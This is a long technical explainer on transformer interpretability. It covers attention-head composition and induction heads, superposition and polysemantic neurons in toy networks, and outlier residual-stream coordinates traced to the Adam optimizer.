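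Unlike Q- and K-composition, V-composition doesn't change the attention pattern. If one head moves information from position A to position B and another moves it from B to C, the pair acts like a single head that moves it from A to C. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. A virtual head could, for instance, attend to the subject of the previous clause.

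"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested whether virtual heads mattered in a two-layer model by running it with frozen attention patterns. The first run saved the heads' outputs without adding them to the residual stream, which left only the direct path. The second run added the saved outputs to the stream, which allowed paths through one head, and a third allowed paths through two. Allowing paths through two heads improved the model's predictions very little. This result concerns only V-composition, because the frozen patterns already include any effects on queries and keys.

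Researchers can also cut one route at a time. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) does this to learn which routes a two-layer model uses for indirect object identification. In this task, the model has to complete a sentence like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a key to" with "Anna".

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found that the models used composition mainly for induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains "Barack Obama" and the latest token is a second "Barack", an induction head makes "Obama" more likely as the next prediction.

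1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before. At the earlier "Obama", it adds information about "Barack" to the stream.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its key at "Obama" from that information, so the key describes the token before "Obama". This is K-composition.
3. At the latest position, the induction head computes its query from the embedding of "Barack". The query matches the key at "Obama", so the head attends there.
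4. The head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Obama".

The match in the third step is an entry of the matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E, where W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV to the previous-token head. This matrix also maps tokens to tokens, and the mechanism works if its diagonal entries are large, so that each token matches itself. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to the start of the text and does nothing.

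A one-layer model can't do this, because its key at "Obama" contains no information about the previous token. It can copy "Obama" after "Barack" only if it learned during training that the two go together. *Attention with Markov* reports the same difference in models trained on Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the previous one. Transformers with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads. Single-layer transformers could not develop them, and often got stuck predicting from the overall frequency of each symbol.

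Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Learned knowledge of which words go together is useless on such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also supported the account, since both the matching matrix and the OV matrix of every induction head had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues. The researchers had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, but that did not guarantee this result. A strong connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and the selection did not require the OV circuits to copy.

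Induction heads also show why attention patterns alone can mislead. The pattern of a previous-token head does not show that an induction head depends on its output to continue sequences.

The mechanism differs slightly in masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The current token is hidden, so the model has to search using a neighbour instead. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) split the attention scores of the induction heads in six such models into contributions from different parts of the stream. The largest contribution, between 2.7 and 8.3, came from the term in which a first-layer head supplies both the query and the key. Every other term contributed less than 2.4.

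### The corrected diagram

Elhage and colleagues scored every pair of heads to find which ones combine. Their score for K-composition is ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖), where W_OV again belongs to the earlier head and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. From each score they subtracted the value expected for random matrices. Their diagram of a two-layer model shows a single first-layer head feeding the keys of several second-layer heads, and no other significant composition.

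They later found a bug in their code, which had moved matrices from one end of a product to the other to save computation. This is safe when computing eigenvalues but not when computing the Frobenius norm. For example, if A has a single 1 in its top right corner and B has a single 1 in its top left corner, AB is zero but BA is not, even though both products have only zero eigenvalues.

The faulty score happened to measure how much of the later head's query is built from the same subspace that the earlier head moved information into. Induction heads need exactly this, so the score highlighted induction and filtered out most other composition. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction leaves the account of how induction heads work intact,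 but it refutes the claim that the model contained almost no other composition.

### What the method leaves out

An expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, all derived from the embeddings and the head's 98,304 value and output weights. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model to understanding a large database. How the model works is clear, but it contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind. A single entry can also be misleading, since it may be zero only because another head already produces the same effect.

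The derivation also leaves out normalization, which divides each vector by its size and so depends on the input. This division rescales all the paths at a position equally within one layer, but differently across layers, so the strengths of paths that pass through different layers are hard to compare.

The most serious gap is the MLP layers. In a standard transformer with a stream of d coordinates, each layer has 4d² weights in its four attention matrices and 8d² in its two MLP matrices, so the MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters. Elhage and colleagues thought their method could explain even less than the remaining third, because many heads interact with MLP layers. We can still multiply a neuron's input weights by W_E to get each token's direct effect on the neuron, and W_U by its output weights to get the neuron's direct effect on the logits. But we can't multiply through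 the neuron's non-linearity, so we would need to know what the neuron itself represents.

### A map of whole models

Elhage and colleagues expected some attention circuits in full language models to be readable anyway, because heads in those models still interact directly with each other. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) applied a version of their composition score to every part of seven such models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

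Wang's coupling coefficient is C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖), where W is the matrix a component uses to write to the stream and R is the matrix a later component uses to read from it. For two heads, C is the composition score, and for two neurons, it is the absolute cosine between the first neuron's output weights and the second's input weights. Rotating the stream doesn't change C. If the two components had random orientations, C² would average exactly 1/d, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small. Wang also derived the variance, so one can calculate how far any score is from chance.

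*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) had already ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. Its measure compares the subspaces two heads use but, according to Wang, ignores how strongly each head uses each direction within them. It also leaves out the MLP layers.

In untrained models, only 2–3% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations above chance, and about as many were more than two below. After training, 70–89% of pairs fell into one of these two groups. In GPT-2 small, K-composition was above chance for 55% of pairs and below it for 34%, while V-composition was above chance for 25% and below it for 65%. The weak V-composition fits its small role in the 2021 models, but Wang has no explanation for it. Neurons also connect directly to each other. Among the 623 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2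 small, essentially none would have an absolute cosine above 0.23 by chance, but Wang found 78,861.

Trained weights easily exceed a baseline of random orientation, as Wang acknowledges. Wang therefore kept only connections for the map that stood out among trained pairs of the same kind and the same distance apart, which left 1,051 of the 28,512 connections between heads in GPT-2 small. A clustering algorithm then divided the heads into five communities. One community, with 30 heads, contained all five of the model's main induction heads, and a known previous-token head was the strongest K-composition partner of each induction head.

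Wang describes this as recovering the induction circuit blind, which is true only of the connections. Wang had identified the five induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens. Without that step, the map would have shown 30 connected heads but not what they do.

Wang then tested the community by replacing what each of its heads reads with an average, which removes any dependence on the text. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by a copy of that block. The induction gain is how much better the model predicts the second block than the first. The table shows the share of this gain that each intervention removed. The layer-matched controls are random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the community, and the size-matched controls are random sets of the same total size drawn only from outside it.

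| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads only | Whole community | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
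| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The results for the two smaller GPT-2 models are convincing. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five heads that look most like induction heads hardly affects copying, while removing the whole community almost abolishes it, so other heads in the community must be able to take over. Studying only those five heads would have missed this. The GPT-Neo result supports no conclusion, because removing random sets of heads did nearly as much damage, which Wang reports as a caveat. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43% of all heads, and the layer-matched control had to include 222 of them. The size-matched control is cleaner, but a community that large does little to narrow down which heads matter for copying.

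Wang also used the coupling coefficients to find two directions in the stream that seem critical for induction. Deleting them destroyed 82–96% of the gain in six models, compared with at most 3% for two random directions. But it also made ordinary text harder to predict. In the Pythia models, the loss rose by at least 8 nats, which multiplies perplexity by at least about 3,000, so the deletion damaged much more than induction. The analysis also used more than the weights. Pythia uses rotary position embeddings and has no matrix of positions to read, so Wang estimated one from activations.

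The map shows which components could communicate, but Wang says it does not show which ones do on a given text. For example, Wang leaves out the composition term in which one head supplies both the query and the key, after proving that its normalized score can't exceed the score for either side alone. Yet that term was the largest in the masked diffusion models. The two results are compatible because the proof concerns the sizes of matrices, while an attention score also depends on the vectors that a text produces.

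### Looking inside a single head

A composition score treats a head as one unit, but a head of size 64 could do several things at once. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, where the u's are perpendicular to each other and so are the v's. For an OV matrix, each term reads from one direction of the stream and writes to another with strength σ_k. For a QK matrix, each term pairs a direction on the query side with one on the key side. Since the decomposition applies to the products, the arbitrary coordinates inside the head don't affect it.

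Ahmad and colleagues then looked for the directions that matter for a particular task. They gave each direction a mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few directions as possible. For the OV and MLP matrices, they replaced whatever the masks removed with activations from an altered prompt. Masking 91% of the directions lowered accuracy on indirect object identification from 0.79 to 0.70. Masking 97% lowered accuracy on choosing between "he" and "she" from 0.77 to 0.75. Keeping the same number of directions, chosen by size or at random, gave worse results.

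They also masked 95% of the directions on a task in which the model has to name a year later than a given one. They describe the impact as minimal, but the masked model's exact match score on this task was only 0.33, compared with 0.77 and 0.86 on the other tasks.

Earlier work had identified head 6 in layer 9 as a "name mover" that copies names in indirect object identification. (It also belongs to the induction community on Wang's map.) One of its QK directions separated people from actions, with scores of about +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words like "went" and "gave". Another responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention, and a third responded almost exclusively to the first token of the text. So "name mover" describes what the head achieves on this task through several distinct operations.

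The evidence that the model uses such directions is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues could reverse its choice of pronoun by setting a few OV directions to their average values for the opposite gender, but near-complete reversal required also amplifying them, by a factor of 20 in one experiment. This shows that the directions can control the answer, but not that they normally do. The method depends on data as well as weights, because Ahmad and colleagues trained the masks on examples of each task.

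They concede that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to separate operations. One reason to doubt this assumption is that singular directions are always perpendicular. If a head's operations use overlapping directions, as we would expect from superposition, the decomposition will mix them together.

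## How neurons come to respond to several features in toy networks

To follow a circuit through an MLP layer, we need to know what the layer's neurons represent, but most neurons have no simple description. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write a short explanation capturing more than half of a neuron's variance for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. The reason is hard to find by studying language models, because nobody has a list of their true features. For *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues therefore trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen, so they could see how the networks represented each one.

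### Storing features that outnumber the dimensions

The input to these networks is a vector x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column W_i is the direction of feature i in the hidden space. The transposed matrix maps the hidden vector back to the features, and the bias b adds a constant to each output. Training minimizes the loss L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i. Elhage and colleagues call this network the ReLU output model and compare it with a linear model that lacks the final ReLU.

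Elhage and colleagues first gave a linear model and a ReLU model 20 features of decreasing importance and five hidden dimensions. The linear model always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU model did the same when most features were active at once. As the features became sparser, it also kept less important ones, in overlapping directions. At first, two features shared a line and pointed in opposite directions, which the researchers call an antipodal pair. Other arrangements appeared as the model represented more features.

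One arrangement is a regular pentagon, which appeared when a toy network had to fit five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, into two dimensions. Neighbouring feature directions are 72 degrees apart, so if each has length one, their dot product is 0.31. Directions that aren't neighbours are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.81.

If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, then Wᵀh is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). ReLU turns the negative entries into zeros. A bias of −0.31 on every output removes the remaining interference but also lowers the feature's own value, which leaves (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). Making the directions 1.2 times as long and setting the bias to −0.45 corrects this, giving almost exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Weak features still come out too low, so an input of 0.5 becomes 0.27. The trained networks had a slightly negative bias and somewhat longer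 directions.

Errors can be much worse when two features are active. With directions of length one and a bias of −0.31, the network correctly reconstructs neighbouring features 1 and 2 as (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). But if features 1 and 3 are active, their directions add up to a vector along feature 2's direction, and the output is (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0). Both active features are missing from this output, and feature 2 appears in it even though it was inactive.

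The pentagon is therefore useful only if features are rarely active together. When each feature is active 5% of the time, 90% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, compared with 16% when each is active half the time.

### Why a linear model never does this

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works out a smaller case. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and they share one dimension as an antipodal pair, so h = f₁ − f₂. Reading them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) is correct unless both are active, in which case h is zero and both seem absent. The expected squared error is 2p². Storing only f₁ and always answering 0 for f₂ gives an expected error of p. If p is 5%, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 with f₂ dropped. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half.

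Without a ReLU, h is just as ambiguous when only one feature is active, because a linear readout for f₁ also changes whenever f₂ does. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. In total, this explains no more variance than storing one feature perfectly and always guessing the average for the other.

If we read the pentagon linearly through Wᵀ, each input with a single active feature of value 1 produces a squared error of 1.5, which adds up to 7.5 over the five features. Giving two features perpendicular axes and dropping the other three produces a total error of only 3. Making the features rarer multiplies both totals by the same factor, so sparsity never changes which arrangement is better. With ReLU and a bias of −0.31, the pentagon's total error on these five inputs falls to about 0.5. Other errors occur only when two or more features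 are active, and they become negligible as features become rarer.

### How many features fit

A feature in these networks can be absent, share dimensions with others, or have a dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues studied the case of two features and one dimension, varying the features' sparsity and relative importance. They found sharp boundaries between these outcomes, both in trained networks and in calculations. Several outside researchers replicated the basic results. One of them, Tom McGrath, found an exact solution for the case without a bias and showed that two features can also point the same way when both are important and not very sparse, so the network can't tell them apart.

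Larger networks can change more smoothly. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the same toy model with many features and dimensions. As they increased the width, the network went continuously from representing some of the features to representing all of them. The width at which this happened grew in proportion to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor.

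When there are many equal features, they often form small groups, such as antipodal pairs, triangles and pentagons, with each group in its own perpendicular subspace. A feature in a pair takes up half a dimension, and one in a pentagon takes up two fifths. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly a peculiarity of their toy model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) provides some support for this by analyzing a slightly different model, in which many features get either a full dimension or none. According to Shi and colleagues, features share dimensions in that model only if their values have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which is often true of sparse features.

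### When the neurons themselves are readable

The hidden layer of the ReLU output model has no non-linearity, so we can rotate it freely, like the residual stream, and the individual entries of W have no meaning on their own. The product WᵀW stays the same under any rotation, and its entries are the overlaps between pairs of features.

However we rotate the pentagon, each coordinate responds to at least four of the five features. A coordinate does not respond to a feature only if the feature's direction is perpendicular to that coordinate's axis, and at most one feature can be, because no two of the five directions lie on the same line.

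Elhage and colleagues then added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). This gives the layer a privileged basis, and each row of W shows which features one neuron responds to. They used 10 features and five neurons. Because such small networks are hard to optimize, they trained 1,000 networks for each example and kept the one with the lowest loss.

With dense features, each neuron responded to a single feature. With sparser features, some neurons responded to several while others still responded to one, and as sparsity increased further, neurons gradually came to respond to more features. So the privileged basis encouraged features to line up with neurons, but sparsity could outweigh this effect.

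This network has a serious weakness as a model of an MLP layer. Its task is to copy the input, which the hidden ReLU only makes harder. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden layer a bias, training made the bias positive, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

### Computing with shared neurons

To avoid this, they allowed features to be negative and trained another network to output the absolute value of each one. This task needs the hidden ReLU, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this formula, using one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side.

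With 40 neurons, the formula covers only 20 features, but Elhage and colleagues gave the network 100 features. When the features were dense, each neuron again responded to one feature. When they were sparse enough, neurons responded to several. The network then approximated the absolute value of more features than it had neurons, so it was computing in superposition as well as storing features that way.

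At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. Many other neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, while its weaker activations would have mixed causes. Researchers have described many neurons in language models similarly.

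Elhage and colleagues traced how features shared some neurons. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and send ½ of the result to the first output and 2 times the result to the second. If x₂ = −1 and x₁ = 0, the neuron's value is ½, so it adds the correct 1 to the second output and only ¼ to the first. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, its value is 2, so it adds the correct 1 to the first output but a spurious 4 to the second. Another neuron then pushes the second output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. The two features can share the neuron because the error in the first output is small and the network removes the large error in the second.

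Computing with features generally takes more dimensions than storing them. Shi and colleagues discuss a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on yes-or-no features. If only a few of d features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed to store them grows as log d. To be able to compute any chosen list of d statements of the form "A and B are both present", a network of fixed depth and precision needs a width that grows at least as fast as √(d log d). Ignoring constant factors, a million features would need roughly 20 dimensions for storage and 4,000 for computation. A network built for one particular list might need fewer dimensions for computation.

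Researchers also disagree about how readily training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest, which they took as evidence of computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) disputes this. Shi and colleagues explain that the network's residual connection and random embedding had added a small linear mixture of the features to the task. The advantage disappeared when this mixture was removed.

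Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the task without the mixture. Under the usual squared error, it served half the features and dropped the others. When they raised errors to the fourth power instead, which penalizes the large errors from dropped features much more heavily, it served all 100. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. In every pair they tested, moving one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons switched the strongest output to that other feature, which is good evidence that the network used the shared code. The absolute-value network had already shared neurons under squared error, though, so the choice of loss can't be the whole explanation.

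### Two sources of polysemantic coordinates

A coordinate can respond to several features even when there are enough dimensions for each feature to have its own. Suppose feature A has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and feature B has the direction (−0.71, 0.71). Both coordinates are polysemantic because they respond to both features, but there is no superposition, since the directions are perpendicular and the features don't interfere. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, each coordinate responds to only one feature.

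No rotation can align the pentagon's five features with two axes, and no linear map can recover five independent values from two numbers. Recovering them requires a non-linear step and an assumption about which features are likely to be active together.

Activations can't be negative just after a ReLU, and two vectors without negative entries are perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both. So if each feature on its own adds a non-negative vector, any two features that share a neuron must overlap. For example, their directions might be (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). A rotation can't separate these two features, but a more general linear map can. The strength of the first feature equals ⁴⁄₃ of the first neuron's activation minus ⅔ of the second's. Overlap alone therefore doesn't show that a layer has more features than neurons.

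In a non-privileged basis, such as that of the residual stream, we should expect polysemantic coordinates with or without superposition, because the axes are arbitrary.

A polysemantic neuron in an MLP layer is more informative, because the non-linearity makes features somewhat more likely to align with individual neurons. If they haven't aligned, something must have outweighed that tendency. It could be superposition, but *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) rightly treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons rather than a synonym for polysemanticity.

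### Other explanations

Features may fail to line up with neurons even when there are enough neurons for all of them. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives several reasons, including that training may settle on a good solution that isn't the best one, and that a network may merge features that usually occur together. Elhage and colleagues observed such merging in a toy network with three pairs of features, where the two features in each pair were always active together. As they made the features less sparse, each pair collapsed into a single direction.

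A neuron may also respond to several features because the calculation requires it. To multiply two numbers, a network can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and a four-neuron network trained for the essay learned roughly this. Its neurons respond to both x and y, even though there are only two inputs and no superposition. One could argue that x + y and x − y are the real features here, as the essay concedes.

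Another possibility is that some features aren't directions. The essay cites an experiment from the *Polytope Lens* paper in which scaling up the activations of one layer of InceptionV1 changed the image's label, in one case from "cougar" to "fire screen". This is weak evidence that some features aren't directions. We might expect the label to stay the same if directions determined the features and length only their strength, but later layers have biases, so scaling can change which neurons pass their thresholds even if every feature is a direction.

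A network could also use a dense code, like the digits of a binary number, in which only the whole combination means something. Mathematicians have constructed networks that memorize data this way. But these constructions often need extremely large or small weights, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce them, according to the essay.

The best-supported alternative is incidental polysemanticity, which Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied in networks with at least as many neurons as features. The starting weights are random, so two features may begin with their strongest connection to the same neuron. Noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activations, then strengthens each feature's strongest connection and removes the others, which leaves both features on that neuron. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, we would expect about five pairs to collide. *Towards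 Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises the finding that a constant fraction of collisions can survive training. Two features on one neuron lie on the same line, so rotating the axes doesn't separate them.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger provide further evidence for this. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, they reported that a different way of initializing and training toy networks made the neurons monosemantic, in some limits apparently without hurting performance. So at least some polysemanticity in toy networks depends on where training starts.

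### Evidence from language models

Toy networks show that superposition can make neurons polysemantic, but they can't show how often it does so in language models. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each proposed cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* attributes a substantial fraction of polysemanticity to superposition, but states that it has no concrete demonstration of the other causes in real models.

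Some recent evidence fits the toy models well. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that if many features share m dimensions, their squared overlaps average 1/m, so the loss from interference should fall as 1/m. In their fit to open-weight language models of different widths, the loss fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). They treated each token as a feature and examined only the output head. Overlap is unavoidable there because the vocabulary is larger than the width, so we can't infer from the match what happens in the middle layers.

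The evidence for those layers is less direct. A network that computes in superposition has to keep interference from building up from layer to layer. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions a study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that found signs of feature-specific error correction in large language models. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations in the data influence which features a toy network places together, which suggests that different models might make similar choices. Consistent with this, *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found that interference between unrelated features in two small language models carried over to larger ones, so the pairings are not purely random.

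Other work suggests that common measurements overstate superposition. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about both money and rivers may just be detecting the word, but a standard metric counts two unrelated concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tests this with 407 ambiguous words in nine transformers, ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. It compares MLP activations for the same word with different meanings and for different words with the same meaning.

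In every model, inputs that shared a word produced more similar activations than inputs that shared a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. In GPT-2 the effect shrank with depth, as we would expect if the model computes meaning gradually. About 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated the flagged neurons shared a word form. Ait Hou and Hwa used only ambiguous words, so the figure for ordinary text could be quite different.

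They also devised a correction for polysemanticity scores. In GPT-2, it cleared about 10% of the neurons that the standard score had flagged, averaged over the layers, and left the other 90% or so unexplained. They describe the 10% figure as a conservative lower bound because they corrected only for the 50 neurons that detected each word most reliably.

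## Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

While working on storing language models in fewer bits, Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of a trained model's residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. We might have expected the coordinates to look much alike, since we can rotate the stream without changing what the model computes.

Large features are surprising only because they align with the axes. Suppose a model adds a vector of length 20 to a stream with 1,280 coordinates. If the vector's direction is random, each coordinate typically changes by about 20/√1280 ≈ 0.56, which is too little to notice in any single coordinate. To change one coordinate by nearly 20, the vector has to lie almost exactly along that coordinate's axis.

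Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in the same 2023 study in which they rotated a trained model. They first counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6 across 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280.

### The kurtosis test

Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, Elhage and colleagues also wanted a general test for a privileged basis. They chose kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's activation, with coordinates x_1 to x_d and average μ, it is

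kurtosis = mean of (x_i − μ)⁴ / (mean of (x_i − μ)²)²

Kurtosis uses fourth powers, so a few extreme coordinates raise it a great deal. A Gaussian (normal) distribution has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its variance.

The coordinates of a random direction also have a kurtosis of about 3. We can choose a random direction by drawing every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian with mean zero and then scaling the vector to length one. This favours no direction, because the vector's probability density before scaling depends only on its length. The coordinates therefore look like a sample from a Gaussian. If every feature has a random direction, the activation is a weighted sum of such vectors, and a sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. So the activation's kurtosis should be about 3 however many features are active and however strong they are.

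If 1,279 coordinates come from a Gaussian with variance one and the last coordinate is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis over many tokens and found values far above 3. When they randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

An average kurtosis above 3 is evidence that the axes are special. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule this out, because each axis could carry one feature whose strengths follow a Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues thought such features unlikely because they expected most features to be sparse.

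### Normalization and rounding

The outliers did not depend on LayerNorm, which was an obvious candidate for their cause because it depends slightly on the axes. When Elhage and colleagues trained a model with the single-gain RMSNorm described earlier, its activations had tails at least as heavy as with LayerNorm.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a very small number to a very large one loses most of the small one. A model might therefore do better to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But the rotation test showed that the finished model doesn't need its original axes, though rounding could still have influenced the gradients during training.

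To test that, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer multiplied the stream by the same matrix R before reading it and multiplied its output by Rᵀ before writing. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own random matrix. Neither change affects which functions the model can express, because a full matrix multiplication comes just before or after each rotation. Both models trained about as well as the ordinary one.

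In both models, the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But the layers of the shared-rotation model operate on y = Rx rather than on the stream x itself, and in those coordinates the tails were about as heavy as in the ordinary model. In the model with independent rotations, the vectors entering the MLP layers had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers.

We should expect this result for the shared rotation. When a layer adds Rᵀ times its output to x, it adds the plain output to y, so in exact arithmetic y behaves like the stream of an ordinary model. Only the rounding differs, because the computer performs the additions in the coordinates of x. The outliers appeared along the axes of y, the coordinates in which the layers store their weights. If rounding in the additions had caused them, they should have appeared along the axes of x.

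The independent rotations show that a single layer does little on its own to produce outliers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the outliers emerge when all the layers use the same basis and reinforce each other's effects.

### From the weights to the optimizer

The remaining suspect was Adam, the optimizer that trains most transformers. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

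−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient.

Suppose the gradient for two weights stays at (3, 1). SGD moves the first weight three times as far as the second. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, so it moves both weights equally far. If we rotated the axes so that the first pointed along the gradient, the gradient would be (3.16, 0), and Adam would follow it exactly. So the direction of Adam's step depends on the axes, while SGD takes the same step in any rotated coordinates.

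By elimination, Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the strongest remaining basis-dependent operation they knew of. They did not claim to have proved that it caused the outlier coordinates, and an unidentified mechanism could also have been involved.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, tested the hypothesis directly. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout training with SGD. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so they used a small model.

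This is good evidence that the optimizer matters, but weaker evidence that Adam's dependence on the axes is the reason, because Adam and SGD differ in other ways and may find quite different solutions. A better comparison would keep Adam and change only the axes it uses.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, made this comparison with an optimizer they call OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. They trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, using a single gain in each normalization layer and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 3.0 with OrthoAdam, while the perplexity was nearly the same (26.6 and 26.8). RMSProp, which also scales each weight's update separately, gave a kurtosis of 70.5.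 The models trained with SGD, which ran eight times as long, had a kurtosis of 5.0 with momentum and 3.2 without.

Other optimizers give similar results. Shampoo chooses a rotated set of axes from the gradients as training proceeds, and SOAP runs Adam in those axes. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) compared SOAP with AdamW, the common variant of Adam, on a 125-million-parameter model. Kurtosis was 61.4 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP, and perplexity improved from 15.40 to 14.80. (The paper averages each coordinate's squared size over many inputs before computing kurtosis, so its measure has a minimum of 1 and can't be compared with the threshold of 3.) A larger ε, which makes Adam's scaling less uneven, also reduced outliers. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but made training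 much slower.

None of these experiments explains how Adam's uneven scaling produces a few enormous coordinates. Kaul and colleagues observed that the largest weights in their models were those acting on the outlier coordinates, so Adam must have given those weights unusually large updates. Caples and Neuhaus list the exact mechanism as an open question.

### Why changing the optimizer isn't enough

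If Adam were the only cause, training with any optimizer that has no preferred axes should remove the outliers. Muon is a useful test because it has become practical for large models. If a layer's gradient matrix has the singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ, Muon's step is approximately UVᵀ. Rotating the gradient to RG changes the step to RUVᵀ, which is the old step rotated by R, so Muon has no preferred axes.

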